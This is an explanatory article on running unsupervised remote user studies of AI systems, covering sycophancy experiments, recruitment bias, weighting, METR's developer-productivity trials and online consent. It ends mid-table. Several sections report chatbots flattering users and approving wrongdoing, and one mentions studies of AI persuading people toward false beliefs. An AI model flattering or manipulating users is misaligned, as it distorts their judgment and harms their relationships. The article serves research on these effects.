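# Unsupervised remote user studies of AI systems

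## What an unsupervised remote study is, and what it gives up

An unsupervised remote study is one that people complete on their own devices, with no researcher watching or available to help. Psychologists and human-computer interaction researchers have run such studies since the early years of the web. Researchers now also use them to study how people behave with AI systems such as chatbots, and how those systems behave with the public. The method is fast and cheap, and it reaches people who would never visit a university laboratory. But software has to do everything that the researcher in the room used to do, including some things that researchers did without thinking.

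### One study, from invitation to payment

Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2025) used the method in *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* to study sycophancy, the tendency of AI models to flatter users and agree with them too readily. They recruited participants through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay. Participants read a consent form and then saw four kinds of awkward dispute, such as leaving a person out or getting involved in somebody else's business. Those who had never experienced anything "very similar" to any of the four stopped there and were paid for their time at $12 an hour. The others wrote a short account of their own quarrel and discussed it with a chatbot for eight rounds, in a chat window built into the survey page. Afterwards they rated how far they had been in the right, how much they wanted to apologise or make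 amends, how good the chatbot's replies were and whether they would use it again. They were then told that the researchers had fixed the chatbot's stance beforehand. The session took about 20 minutes and paid $4.

The study randomly assigned each participant to one of two chatbots. Both ran on OpenAI's GPT-4o but had different system prompts, the standing instructions a model receives before the user types anything. One prompt told the model to treat the user's actions as "reasonable, justified, and morally acceptable", and the other told it to treat them as the opposite. Researchers call such versions of a study its conditions. Random assignment makes the study an experiment. *Experimentology*, a textbook on psychological methods by Frank, Braginsky and colleagues, describes experiments as the use of random assignment to measure a causal effect. Stubborn people and people with a guilty conscience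 should turn up about equally often in both groups, so a difference in their later answers points to the chatbot. On a seven-point scale, participants who had talked to the approving chatbot rated themselves about one point more in the right than the other group did, and they were about half a point less willing to repair the relationship. They also trusted their chatbot more.

Internal validity is the extent to which a difference like this can be attributed to what the researchers varied. It is high here, but the researchers only compared approval with disapproval. They did not include a neutral chatbot, partly because people tended to read "neutral" replies as approval. The one-point gap is therefore the difference between an approving chatbot and a disapproving one, and the study does not show how much each affected people compared with using no chatbot.

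External validity is how far a result holds for other people, settings and systems, including everyday use. In *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence*, the version published in *Science*, Cheng, Lee and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that all their participants lived in the United States and that the results may not carry over to cultures with other social norms. In two more tightly controlled experiments, people imagined themselves in a written dilemma and read a single prepared reply. The gap in feeling right was 2.07 and 1.55 points in those experiments, against 1.03 when people talked about their own quarrels. Across these three experiments, the effect was smaller in the more realistic setting. A single 20-minute session also can't show how effects change over weeks. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026)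 followed people through weeks of such conversations. Participants went on feeling good in the moment, but they reported less and less satisfaction with their real-world social interactions.

External validity also depends on where the participants come from. Prolific is a marketplace where registered people choose among paid studies. Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk) works the same way, although Amazon built it for businesses to post small jobs. A panel is a pool of vetted people whom a company invites to studies. Participants from both marketplaces and panels have put themselves forward, which researchers call self-selection.

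### What the experimenter did

*Toward Crowdsourced User Studies for Software Evaluation* (Daniel and Kucherbaev, 2016) describes a laboratory user study as instructing, monitoring, interviewing and paying people who are hard to recruit. The experimenter's work can be divided further into six jobs. Each job ensures that an assumption behind the later analysis holds, and in the sycophancy study something else had to do this.

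| The experimenter's job | The assumption it secures | What stood in for it in the sycophancy study |
|---|---|---|
| Confirm who has come | Each record belongs to one real person who fits the study and has not taken it before | Prolific accounts, and participants' own word that they had been in a similar quarrel |
| Explain the study and obtain consent | Participants know what they are agreeing to and can ask about it | A consent form at the start and a written debriefing at the end |
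| Give instructions and repair misunderstandings | Everyone is doing the same task | Written instructions |
| Hold surroundings and equipment constant | People in different conditions differ only in the condition | The same chat window for all; nothing for the room or the device |
| Notice when effort flags | Answers come from attention and from the participant's own thinking | One attention check, a question whose answer shows whether the participant is reading |
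| Keep people until the end | Those who finish are a fair sample of those who started | Payment on completion |

In the Association for Psychological Science's *How to Maintain Data Quality When You Can't See Your Participants*, the psychologist Jennifer Rodd recalls that a brief chat at the laboratory door was enough to confirm participants' basic details, check that they were fluent in the language and make sure they had not taken part before. Everyone then did the experiment in a quiet room on the same carefully selected equipment. Online, she writes, researchers must accept much more uncertainty about who is taking part and under what conditions.

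In an unsupervised remote study, no researcher is present to explain the consent form or the instructions. The textbook chapter *Data collection* advises researchers to talk through consent forms with participants, particularly in person, and acknowledges that few people may engage with a long form online. *Building, Hosting and Recruiting*, a guide to online experiments, says that instructions must be clear on their own to readers who may never have taken part in an experiment. In a laboratory, a confused participant can ask for help or the researcher can notice the confusion, but a participant at home may guess, and the guess is recorded as an answer.

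Losing control over participants' surroundings is less serious, because random assignment spreads noisy kitchens and slow laptops evenly across the conditions. These disturbances usually make a real difference between conditions harder to detect rather than create a false one. Rodd asks researchers to distinguish such problems, which a larger sample can often make up for, from those that would ruin a particular study. For example, participants writing down the answers would ruin a memory experiment, and participants pasting in another chatbot's messages might ruin a chatbot study.

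Random assignment does not protect against dropout, meaning people who leave after receiving a condition and before finishing. It makes the groups alike at assignment but does not keep them alike afterwards. If the people who most hate criticism had quit the chat with the disapproving chatbot, the two groups would no longer have been comparable. The published participant counts give little indication of whether this happened. Of 1,713 recruits, 881 had no suitable quarrel to discuss and 32 failed the attention check, which leaves exactly the 800 whom the researchers analysed. Either nobody left during the chat or the count covers only people who reached the end.

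The experimenter's absence also removes a source of error. *Data collection* notes that a researcher who knows a participant's condition can unintentionally treat people slightly differently and nudge them towards the expected result. This is why laboratories write scripts for their staff and try to hide the conditions from them. A web page gives everyone in a condition the same welcome. Laboratories never fully controlled what participants did, either. Rodd doubts that those left alone in a cubicle stay off their phones.

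### How the method developed

Researchers began moving experiments online soon after the web appeared (Almaatouq, Becker and colleagues, 2020, *Empirica*). By 2000 the psychologist Ulf-Dietrich Reips had listed 18 advantages of web experiments and seven disadvantages, which Ratcliffe, Soave and colleagues (2021) summarise in *Extended Reality (XR) Remote Research*. The disadvantages were repeat submissions, weak experimental control, self-selection, dropout, variation in equipment, limited contact with participants and technical limits. Most of them arose because nobody was doing the jobs listed in the table any more.

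Finding participants remained slow until crowdsourcing marketplaces arrived. Kittur, Chi and Suh (2008), in *Crowdsourcing User Studies With Mechanical Turk*, tested whether MTurk workers could stand in for the participants of an ordinary user study. They paid workers 5 cents for each rating of a Wikipedia article and compared the ratings with those of experienced Wikipedia administrators. All 210 ratings arrived within two days, but their quality was poor. They correlated only weakly with the administrators' ratings (a correlation of 0.50, which narrowly missed statistical significance), and when asked how the article could be improved, workers gave uninformative answers 48.6% of the time. Eight workers accounted for 73% of the suspect responses.

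Kittur and his co-authors then changed the task but kept the pay the same. Before rating an article, workers had to count its references, images and sections and give a few keywords summarizing it. These answers could be checked, and faking them convincingly took about as much effort as doing the work. Uninformative comments fell to 2.5%, the median time on the task rose from a minute and a half to just over four minutes, and the correlation with the administrators' ratings rose to 0.66. Much later practice follows from this result. When no one is present to notice that a participant has stopped trying, researchers can design the task so that honest work is the easiest way to finish it.

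Psychologists adopted the marketplaces quickly, and by 2015 more than a third of the studies in leading journals of social and personality psychology ran on them, according to *Data collection*. Other sites, such as LabintheWild, rely on unpaid volunteers. The software also improved. Kittur and colleagues had complained that MTurk made it hard even to assign people to different conditions, but Empirica assigns them automatically and provides ready-made stages for consent, instructions and a closing survey.

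When the pandemic closed laboratories, many researchers moved their studies online. Rodd, in *Collecting experimental data online*, thinks a pandemic a few years earlier would have stopped behavioural research almost completely, because the software was not ready. In the Psychonomic Society's *A recipe for moving your physical lab to the online lab*, written during the first lockdowns, a memory researcher describes signing up 800 participants in under 40 minutes. Even fields that depended on special equipment moved to remote studies. In virtual reality, for example, researchers began sending experiments to people who owned headsets. Ratcliffe and colleagues surveyed 46 researchers in that area and found that 37 had run laboratory studies and only 14 had run remote ones. For the following six months, however, 24 planned remote studies and 22 planned laboratory ones.

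In a supervised remote study, also called a moderated one, a researcher meets the participant over video, explains the task and watches them do it. The researcher can do most of an experimenter's usual jobs this way, but the study again requires appointments and staff hours, and the researcher's manner may influence the answers. *Data collection* reports that moderated sessions are common in research with children and rare with adults, because of their cost. Eight hundred 20-minute sessions, held one at a time, would take about 267 hours of a researcher's time.

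### When the thing under study is an AI system

Most of this history concerns studies in which every participant in a condition saw the same thing. Participants who talk to a chatbot can each see something different. In the written-dilemma experiments of Cheng and colleagues, the researchers could print every reply that participants would read. In the live chat, 800 people had 800 different conversations, and the researchers could print only the system prompt. In such a study, each condition fixes the instruction given to the model, and researchers have to check whether the model followed it. Cheng and colleagues did this by comparing how often each version endorsed users' actions, and found that the approving version did so about as often as leading commercial models.

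The maker of the model can also change it. Several versions have been called "GPT-4o". For their written replies the researchers used the one dated 20 November 2024, which came before an update that drew public complaints for being "overly sycophantic". If a study had used whichever version was current, the maker could have changed its central variable partway through without participants seeing any sign of it on their screens. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) tested two models. Participants faced a decision task, and some first discussed it with a chatbot that had either a baseline or a more sycophantic system prompt. These participants were also randomly assigned to either GPT-4o or the newer GPT-5.2, so that the researchers could check whether the result was specific to one model.

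Participants can also use AI to produce their answers. The redesign on MTurk worked because a believable fake took as much effort as an honest answer. An AI model can count an article's references and write keywords and a thoughtful comment in seconds, so a believable fake now takes less effort than an honest answer.

Some confusion in this field comes from mixing up the behaviour of users (what people believe, decide or do after dealing with an AI system) with the behaviour of the system (what it says, and to whom). Cheng and colleagues studied both, but needed participants only to study users. They tested the systems by giving 11 models thousands of written requests and statements, including 2,000 posts from a Reddit forum whose members had judged the writer to be in the wrong. The models sided with the writer in 51% of those cases. They studied users through experiments, some of which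 used written dilemmas and asked participants to write a message to the other person in the dispute. In those experiments, 75% of participants who had read a disapproving reply apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had read an approving one.

An inattentive participant directly spoils a measurement of users, but affects a measurement of the system mainly by sending unnatural messages. The Reddit posts have a related weakness, since the posters were writing to other people and could not reply to the model. The posts show how models respond to a finished story, and a conversation in which the user pushes back may go differently.

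It also matters whether a study uses an API or a chat product. An API (application programming interface) lets software send text to an AI model directly, without the consumer app and usually without any memory of the user. A chat product such as ChatGPT combines a model with the company's system prompt, the user's settings and past conversations, and an interface that the company can change at any time. Participants in *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* talked to a model through OpenAI's API, in a chat window that the researchers controlled. This setup allows a clean comparison between two prompts. But the chatbot that people use in their own accounts may answer them differently after months of conversation, and an experiment run through the API cannot detect any such difference.

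## Recruiting participants: who takes part and who stays away

University laboratories mostly recruit their own students, so a common argument for running studies online is that it brings in a wider range of people. How far this is true depends on what people must own, know and care about to take part.

### One lesson, at home and in the laboratory

*Conducting Unsupervised Virtual Reality User Studies Online* describes an experiment that University of Copenhagen researchers ran both online and in their laboratory during the pandemic. Participants put on a virtual-reality headset and took a lesson about viruses. The online group was 161 people who answered posts on social media and used their own headsets at home. The laboratory group was 185 university students who took part for course credit. Neither group resembled the general public. The online group was 83% male, with an average age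 of 23.5, while the laboratory group was 79% female, with an average age of 27.5.

Across their online studies, the researchers had 226 participants, of whom 86% were men, 12% were women and 2% were non-binary. The median age was 26, and most had used a headset more than fifty times. The group was more diverse geographically, with only about half living in the United States and the rest spread over several continents, but most came from English-language Reddit forums for headset owners.

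Participants had to own one particular headset, see the post, and install an app from an unofficial store. Each step excluded some of the public. Recruiting on a different site would not have helped much, because the skew begins with who buys headsets. The researchers cite a survey of headset owners on MTurk and Prolific that also found very few women or older people.

How much a skewed sample matters depends on what the study measures. The Copenhagen team cites evidence that simulator sickness, the nausea some people feel in virtual reality, increases with the share of women in a sample. A study with 86% men could therefore make a headset seem more comfortable than it is. Expert users are also a poor guide to whether beginners can follow an interface, though the novelty of virtual reality is less likely to inflate their ratings.

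### The routes and whom they reach

Each way of recruiting has its own filter. The table gives the usual tendencies, and a particular study can depart from them.

| Route | How people arrive | Whom it reaches | Whom it tends to miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | A company invites its members | A spread of ages, regions and incomes, if the company has recruited for it | People who ignore invitations; rare specialists |
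| Marketplace | Registered people choose from a list of paid studies | People with a computer, spare time and a use for small payments | Highly paid professionals; people who are rarely online |
| Volunteer site | Visitors come out of curiosity | People who enjoy testing themselves | People who don't care about the topic or can't afford unpaid time |
| Interest forum | Members see a post | Experienced users, quickly | Beginners, and people who tried the product and gave up |
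| Direct invitation | Researchers write to people on a list | Members of a chosen profession | Most of the list, who never reply |

The most careful panels invite people at randomly chosen postal addresses and lend a device to those who have none, while others take anyone who answers an advertisement. Volunteer sites such as LabintheWild offer participants a personal result instead of payment, such as how their score compares with other people's, so nobody has a financial reason to lie about qualifying. But the topic then largely determines who takes part, and a test called "How well do you understand AI?" would attract some kinds of people more than others.

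On marketplaces, people may claim a skill they lack to get into a paid study. Reid, Wagner and colleagues (2022), in *Software Engineering User Study Recruitment on Prolific*, looked for programmers who could use Node.js, a system for running JavaScript code. They admitted only people who had told Prolific that they could program, then asked them again in a screening survey that paid £0.35. Of the 680 people who responded, 33% contradicted their Prolific profiles. After further checks, 428 remained, of whom 206 said they programmed in Node.js. Only 55 of those passed a test of seven short coding questions, the last of which asked them to run a snippet and report the result. The screening cost £193, and 85% of the programmers it found were men, in line with other studies of software engineers. AI models can now answer such questions, so the same test would be a weaker filter today.

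In spring 2026, METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, surveyed 349 technical workers about how much AI helped them (METR, 2026). It approached people through GitHub (a site where programmers share code), academic directories, X and its staff's own contacts. Only about 2% of those it emailed replied, even though it paid most participants, on average $200 each. Half of the sample regularly used Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. The median participant estimated that AI increased the value of their work by 1.4 to 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

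A different mix of participants would have given a different figure, because people who used AI more reported larger gains and METR's own staff reported the smallest of any group. METR suspects its staff were more cautious because they knew about its earlier finding that people overestimate how much AI helps them.

### Quotas, strata and weights

Researchers can correct some of these imbalances while they recruit. They can set a quota, which is a target number for a group, and close the study to women over 55, for example, once enough of them have taken part. Stratified sampling divides the population into groups, called strata, and draws people at random from each. Strictly, this requires a list of the whole population. A marketplace lists only its members, so stratified recruitment there means filling a quota for each stratum with whoever volunteers.

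Weighting corrects an unbalanced sample afterwards by counting some answers more than others. Suppose the 226 headset owners had to represent a population that is half men. The sample contains 194 men and 32 other people, treated here as one group, while an even split would have 113 of each. Each man therefore gets a weight of 113/194, or about 0.58, and each of the others gets a weight of 113/32, or about 3.5. If 70% of the men and 40% of the others liked a new interface, the unweighted figure would be 66% and the weighted figure 55%.

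The weighted figure is less precise, because 32 people now supply half of it. Statisticians express the loss as an effective sample size, which is the number of equally weighted people who would give the same precision:

effective sample size = (sum of weights)² / (sum of squared weights)

Here the weights add up to 226, which squared is 51,076. The squared weights add up to about 465, of which the 32 people contribute 399. Dividing 51,076 by 465 gives about 110. The researchers would have paid 226 people but got the precision of an even sample of about 110, with a margin of error about 43% wider than an even sample of 226 would give. A quota of 113 in each group would have avoided the loss, if they could have found 113 headset owners who were not men.

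Weighting also assumes that the 32 participants are typical of the people they represent. Whether they are is the harder problem, and a larger sample does not solve it. If half of all adults are enthusiastic about AI, and enthusiasts are four times as likely as others to join a study with "AI" in its title, they will make up 80% of the sample. If 80% of enthusiasts and 40% of others trust a chatbot, the study will report that 72% of people trust it, when the true figure is 60%.

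Weighting by sex and age would not change the 72% if enthusiasts were equally over-represented in every sex and age group. Researchers could ask participants how enthusiastic they are, but to turn the answers into weights they would need to know how enthusiastic the whole population is, which no census records. Even with that figure, they would have to assume that the few sceptics who joined think like the many who did not.

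### HUMAINE: ranking chatbots with a stratified sample

HUMAINE, a ranking of chatbots by human preference, is the largest attempt to apply these methods to AI systems. Petrova, Gordon and Blindow (2026), in *Unpacking Human Preference for LLMs*, designed it as an alternative to Chatbot Arena, a public website where visitors compare two anonymous models and vote. They object that Arena's voters are self-selected and that nobody knows who they are. All three work for Prolific, which sells access to participants, so they have a commercial interest in this argument.

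One study recruited 23,404 people in the United States and the United Kingdom through Prolific, at £9 an hour, to compare 28 models. It divided each country separately by age (three groups), ethnicity (four) and political affiliation (three in the US, five in the UK), which gave 22 strata. Each participant chose a topic and typed messages that went to two unnamed models at once. After at least three turns, the participant said which model was better overall and on four narrower qualities, or called a tie.

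Every stratum had between 1,848 and 2,636 comparisons. Small groups, such as supporters of a minor party, are therefore much larger in the sample than in the country. This lets the researchers estimate each group's preferences separately, and weighting then restores the groups to their real size. Their statistical model gives every chatbot a general skill score and adds adjustments for the participant's age group, ethnic group and political group. The gap between two chatbots, η, determines the chance that the first one wins:

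P(first wins) = e^η / (e^η + e^−η + ν)

Here ν reflects how readily people declare ties. With η at 0.5 and ν at 0.3, the first chatbot would win about 65% of comparisons, lose about 24%, and tie the rest. To produce the final ranking, the researchers average each chatbot's adjustments, weighted by the groups' shares of the population. They describe these shares as census data, but neither country's census collects data on party, so the political weights must come from another source.

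Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro came first, with a 95.6% probability of being the best of the 28. Rankings differed between groups, mainly by age. A model's rank within an age group differed from its overall rank by 2.8 places on average, compared with 1.5 for political groups and 1.3 for ethnic groups. Mistral's Magistral Medium ranked first among Americans aged 18 to 34 and fifth among those over 55. In the UK it fell from second to tenth. Many of the lower-ranked models were too close to separate, so chance would move some of them a few places in any subgroup. But chance affects political and ethnic groups too, so the larger shift by age is more convincing.

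HUMAINE did not stratify by gender or education. Its model adds the demographic adjustments together, so it cannot represent a preference that appears only among, say, young Republicans. Participants had all joined Prolific and chosen a study that involved chatting with AI, so weighting the results cannot show what people who would never do so prefer.

The HUMAINE data have since grown, and *Robust AI Evaluation through Maximal Lotteries* (2026) draws on 174,000 votes covering 33 models. In the subset of 15 models it analyses, four ethnic groups cast between 1,392 and 14,266 votes each. Balanced recruitment does not balance every dimension, because people recruited to fill an age or party quota usually belong to a large ethnic group.

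Recruitment outside English-speaking countries is still limited. Petrova and her co-authors recruited only in the US and the UK because of their budget and the need for population figures to calculate the weights. Prolific's *HUMAINE* page now lists participants from the Asia-Pacific region, the Middle East and North Africa as additions to the core pool. Including them in the weighted ranking would require population figures for each new country. METR's survey of technical workers was similarly skewed, with about half of its respondents in the United States and a quarter in Europe.

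### METR's productivity experiments

Demographic imbalance is easier to see than the problem in METR's experiments on programmers, where some people stayed away because of what the studies were trying to measure.

The first experiment ran from February to June 2025. Sixteen experienced open-source developers listed 246 tasks from their own to-do lists and predicted how long each would take with and without AI. METR then randomly assigned each task to be done with AI tools allowed or forbidden. It paid the developers $150 an hour, and they recorded their screens as they worked. Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. Afterwards the developers believed that AI had saved them 20% of their time, according to a summary quoted by the programmer Simon Willison.

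In August 2025, METR began a second experiment with 57 developers, 10 of whom had been in the first, and more than 800 tasks. It paid developers $50 an hour. Becker, Rush and colleagues (2026) explain why they no longer trust its results in *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design*. With AI, tasks took the returning developers 18% less time (interval from 38% less to 9% more) and the 47 new developers 4% less time (15% less to 9% more). Both intervals include zero. The returning group's change from a 19% slowdown to an 18% speedup also compares different groups, because the first figure comes from all 16 original developers and the second from the 10 who agreed to come back.

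Many developers were using coding agents, programs that carry out a whole task by themselves, when METR recruited for its study. Some refused to join because they did not want to do half of their work without these agents. Among those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR in a survey that they had not submitted some tasks because they did not want to do them without AI. One wrote, "I avoid issues like AI can finish things in just 2 hours", referring to work that would take 20 hours by hand.

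Random assignment could not correct for the developers' choice of which tasks to submit, because it came after that choice, so the comparison was fair only for the submitted tasks. Suppose that all of a developer's tasks would take equally long without AI, and that AI halves the time for half of them and makes no difference to the rest. The average saving is 25%. If the developer withholds every task that AI would speed up, the experiment will find no saving, however many tasks it includes.

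METR concluded that its estimates were probably a lower bound on the real effect. It thinks that selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but that the missing developers include the heaviest users of AI. It also thinks AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, though it calls its data "only very weak evidence" for the size of the change. The lower pay, $50 an hour instead of $150, probably worsened the selection because it compensated people less for work they would rather not do by hand.

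The lower bound applies to time, not to the value of the work. Some developers said they now chose tasks that suited AI. *Formal Uplift* (Cunningham and Whitfill, 2026), a METR paper on the mathematics of this problem, distinguishes the speedup on the tasks people used to do, the speedup on the tasks they do now, and the gain in value. The speedup on new tasks can greatly exceed the gain in value. For example, someone may use AI to build a data dashboard in an hour that would once have taken a week, even though it was never worth a week of their time.

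METR's time records are also uncertain, because some developers worked on something else while an agent ran and found it hard to say how long the first task had taken. Some developers left tasks unfinished after learning that they could not use AI for them, which is a form of dropout.

*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026), a pseudonymous blogger's reanalysis of data METR released, found a 6% speedup across the whole sample. The speedup was 12% for tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten by at least an hour and 5% for the others. The developer who gained most had an estimated speedup of 25%. This pattern supports METR's account, because developers mostly withheld tasks on which they expected a large saving.

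TFD also made a rough estimate of the speedup for a complete sample, which came to about 20%. It assumes that half of the tasks and half of the developers were missing, and that the missing developers would have gained about as much as the best one in the study or more. TFD chose these assumptions to favour a large effect and does not offer the figure as a best guess. The assumption about tasks is particularly generous, because METR's 30% to 50% is the share of developers who withheld some tasks, and the share of tasks they withheld could be much smaller. TFD also picked the one-hour cut-off after seeing that it produced a larger difference, and reported no measure of uncertainty.

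### What METR and others did next

METR listed six possible approaches: shorter and more intensive experiments, possibly with higher pay; records of real work; better questionnaires; experiments in which everyone does the same task; tests of AI agents working alone; and random assignment of each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. This last design would stop people from withholding particular tasks, but more of them would refuse to join, since they could face weeks without AI. It would also need more participants to detect the same effect.

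In METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026), Michal Bravansky and Khalid Mahamud had participants spend eight hours speeding up a program that trains AI models. They randomly assigned each participant to one of two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Fable 5. People with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what people with Opus 4.6 achieved in eight, a 1.8-fold speedup. Participants could not pick a convenient task, and nobody had to work without AI, which removed the main reason people decline to take part. However, the study measures only the gain from one model to the next, not how much faster people work with AI than without it, and a single task may suit one model better than another.

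METR has also used evidence that doesn't depend on volunteers submitting tasks. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team examined the company's internal data for 11 weeks, read staff surveys and interviewed about 15 employees. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) summarises the main estimate, which is that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice its previous pace, with a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times depending on the analysis. METR tentatively attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to help from AI. In this assessment Anthropic made the selection, because it decided what METR could see and redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

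According to one published figure, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. From this figure, Thomas Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, calculates that coding agents more than doubled researchers' output, under standard economic assumptions and if the code was as good and as concise as before. Some of his colleagues at METR disagree. His method avoids relying on a doubtful sample of volunteers, but it requires doubtful assumptions about what a line of code is worth.

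A study can avoid relying on a single company by using records from many. Chen and Stratton (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, analysed 300 million work events, such as code changes and calendar entries, from 718 firms. They compared firms that adopted AI coding tools earlier with firms that adopted them later. Productivity in coding rose, but output rose by less, partly because people took longer to review the code that agents produced. Since firms chose when to adopt, the comparison is valid only if early and late adopters would otherwise have followed similar trends.

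Another design gives people a tool instead of taking one away. Anthropic's *Can coding agents accelerate social science?* (2026) recruited social scientists who had not yet adopted coding agents and randomly chose 400 of them to receive two months of Claude Code. Over six months, this group started 14% more empirical projects than the control group but did not submit or post more papers. The study also followed about 250 people who had already adopted coding agents. They were producing more research than the others at the start, so simply comparing users with non-users would have been misleading.

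Participants in this trial had not adopted coding agents by March 2026, so nobody had to give them up. This avoided the reluctance that spoiled METR's second experiment, but these participants may gain less from the agents than people who adopted them quickly. Another limitation is that Anthropic makes the product being tested.

### Keeping self-selection in check

Researchers can leave the topic out of the invitation. "A study about giving advice" will attract fewer AI enthusiasts and repel fewer sceptics than "a study about AI advice". Reid and colleagues recommend stating the skills and equipment participants need. Prolific does not show participants which filters a study uses, so people who cannot do the task will start it unless the invitation states the requirements. An invitation can follow both pieces of advice by naming what a person needs without revealing what the researchers are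 testing. Hiding the topic would not have helped METR, because developers have to know before agreeing that they will do half of the work without AI.

A second safeguard is to record who declines. The Copenhagen team recommends reporting how many people downloaded, installed and completed a study. Reid and colleagues counted 664 people who began their screening survey but gave up their place or ran out of time, almost as many as the 680 who submitted it. Such counts show how much selection there was, and asking those who decline a few questions can show its direction. METR knew its estimate was probably too low only because it had asked developers what they were holding back.

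Researchers who count the withheld tasks can also work out how much those tasks could change the result. For example, if developers withheld a fifth of their tasks and all tasks were of equal length, a measured speedup of 6% would become about 15% overall if AI would have halved the time on the withheld tasks. The speedup would fall to about 5% if AI would have made no difference to them.

Researchers should also assign conditions only after participants have committed to a task or topic. METR did so for each task, but developers could still choose which tasks to submit. In a stricter design, a computer would draw tasks from a project's full list of open tasks. Participants could still refuse a task, and researchers would record every refusal. In a chatbot study, the equivalent is for participants to consent, pass the screening and write down the problem they want to discuss before the software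 assigns them a chatbot. Cheng and colleagues used roughly this order when they had participants describe their quarrels first.

Pay has to be high enough for people to accept the unpleasant condition as well as the pleasant one. METR cut its pay from $150 to $50 an hour as developers were becoming much more attached to AI, so its data cannot show how much each change affected participation. An experiment could settle that by offering different people different rates and comparing who accepts. On a recruitment marketplace, high pay also gives people more reason to claim skills they lack.

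Finally, researchers can copy a question on AI use word for word from a national survey with random sampling, to see whether their participants use chatbots more than the public does. If 70% of the sample uses one every week and the national figure is 40%, researchers can weight the responses to correct for the difference. Weighting can correct for how participants feel about chatbots only if the national survey measured that too.

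## Consent when no researcher is there to answer questions

People who accept an invitation to a remote study have usually seen only its title, duration and payment. Informed consent is the step where they learn what they would be agreeing to and can still refuse. *Inform the uninformed* (2023), a paper on online consent forms, divides consent into disclosure, comprehension, voluntariness and competency (the ability to make the decision). *Ethical Frameworks for Conducting Social Challenge Studies* (Sen, Hébert-Dufresne and colleagues, 2025) adds the practical requirements that participants have time to ask questions before they decide, someone to contact later, and the freedom to leave without penalty.

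A web page works well for disclosure because everyone gets the same text. It may also make refusal easier, since closing a tab is less awkward than walking out on a researcher. But no researcher is there to stop the session if someone becomes upset, and participants understand less because nobody notices their confusion or answers their questions. Online consent forms often hide this problem. For example, the study behind *Daily Turking* (2021), in which MTurk workers did a short task every day, used a form that asked workers to confirm that they had received answers to any questions.

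### How many people understand what they agree to

In *Daily Turking*'s exit survey, only a small fraction of workers seemed to have read and understood the information sheet. Some of the others must have forgotten it, because more than a month had passed since they saw it.

In *Demonstrably Informed Consent in Privacy Policy Flows*, Ma, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) asked 293 parents to imagine that their child wanted to use a learning app, showed them the app's privacy policy and, within minutes, asked six questions about it. Each parent saw one of six designs, from plain text to versions with highlighting, plain-language notes or enforced reading time. On the first attempt at the questions, parents did best with a design that showed seven short slides after the policy, but only 41.7% of those who saw it got at least five answers right. Neither that design nor the runner-up did significantly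 better than plain text, although with about 50 parents per design, the study could easily have missed a moderate improvement.

Three of the designs let parents consent whatever their score. Of those who fell below the threshold, 97.3% consented, so clicking "I agree" is very weak evidence of understanding. The decision was imaginary and the app looked harmless, and some parents might have been more careful with a real decision. The figure also doesn't show that they would have refused if they had understood the policy.

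### A remote consent procedure, step by step

In a study like that of Cheng and colleagues, where people describe a real quarrel and discuss it with a chatbot, the first screen should contain whatever might affect someone's decision to take part: they will write about a personal conflict, an AI will reply, the researchers will keep the conversation, and they can stop at any time. Further details go in sections that participants can open, a format designers call layered text. This shortens the required reading, but many people will never open those sections, so researchers can't put anything there that would change someone's decision.

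A comprehension question comes next. "Who will be able to read your conversation?" works better than "Have you read the information?" because a participant can get it wrong. In three of Ma and colleagues' designs, parents who failed the quiz reviewed the material and tried again, and 66.4% of them improved their scores. Those who failed twice could not consent. This rule protects people who have misunderstood, but it also removes slow readers and people working in a second language, further narrowing a sample already filtered by recruitment. *Daily Turking* points out that a quiz can take longer than a very short task. It suggests that in low-risk studies a fair opportunity to read the information may be enough, though less so when a study collects sensitive information.

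Researchers should ask for consent to recording separately, with neither answer selected in advance. If the study can't work without a transcript, they should state plainly that participants who don't want to be recorded will have to leave. They should also ask separately about later uses of the transcript, because a participant can refuse to let them publish or share it and still take part.

A closed tab may mean a crash, boredom or a decision to withdraw. A "stop and delete my data" button, visible throughout the study, lets participants withdraw unambiguously. Those who change their minds later need a code that identifies their record and a deadline for using it, because researchers cannot find the record once they have removed all identifiers. Paying only on completion penalises people who leave, which researchers can avoid by paying for the time already spent.

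Debriefing means telling participants afterwards what the researchers withheld, as Cheng and colleagues did. It matters most when a study may have left participants with a false belief. In *Large language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracies* (2026), the consent statement warned that information in the study might be inaccurate, and everyone exposed to potentially false claims went through a structured correction before leaving. Online participants who quit halfway miss a debriefing on the last page, so researchers can show it to anyone who presses the stop button and also send it through the marketplace to everyone who started.

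The last step is to give participants a way to get help. An email address is of little use to someone who is upset now. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) ran their own chatbot service for 3,160 people and built software that alerted them immediately to sensitive or unsafe exchanges so that they could respond. Such software does part of the monitoring an experimenter would do, but it relies on what people type, so someone who reads a hurtful reply and closes the window may never trigger an alert.

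Software might also answer questions about the consent form. *Inform the uninformed* explores a chatbot that helps people read it. It would be available at any hour, but researchers would be responsible for its mistakes. In an experiment about chatbots, it would also give participants a conversation with an AI before the one the researchers want to measure. A message box that a researcher staffs while recruitment is open avoids both problems but takes staff time.

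### What a study of an AI system has to disclose

A study that uses a live chatbot raises several matters that an ordinary questionnaire does not.

| What happens | Why participants may not expect it | What researchers can do |
|---|---|---|
| The study stores the chat | The window looks like a private messaging app | State who can read the transcript and for how long |
| The company that provides the model may keep copies | Participants see a university's page, with no sign of the company behind it | Name the company, give its current terms, and warn that deleting the researchers' copy may not delete the company's |
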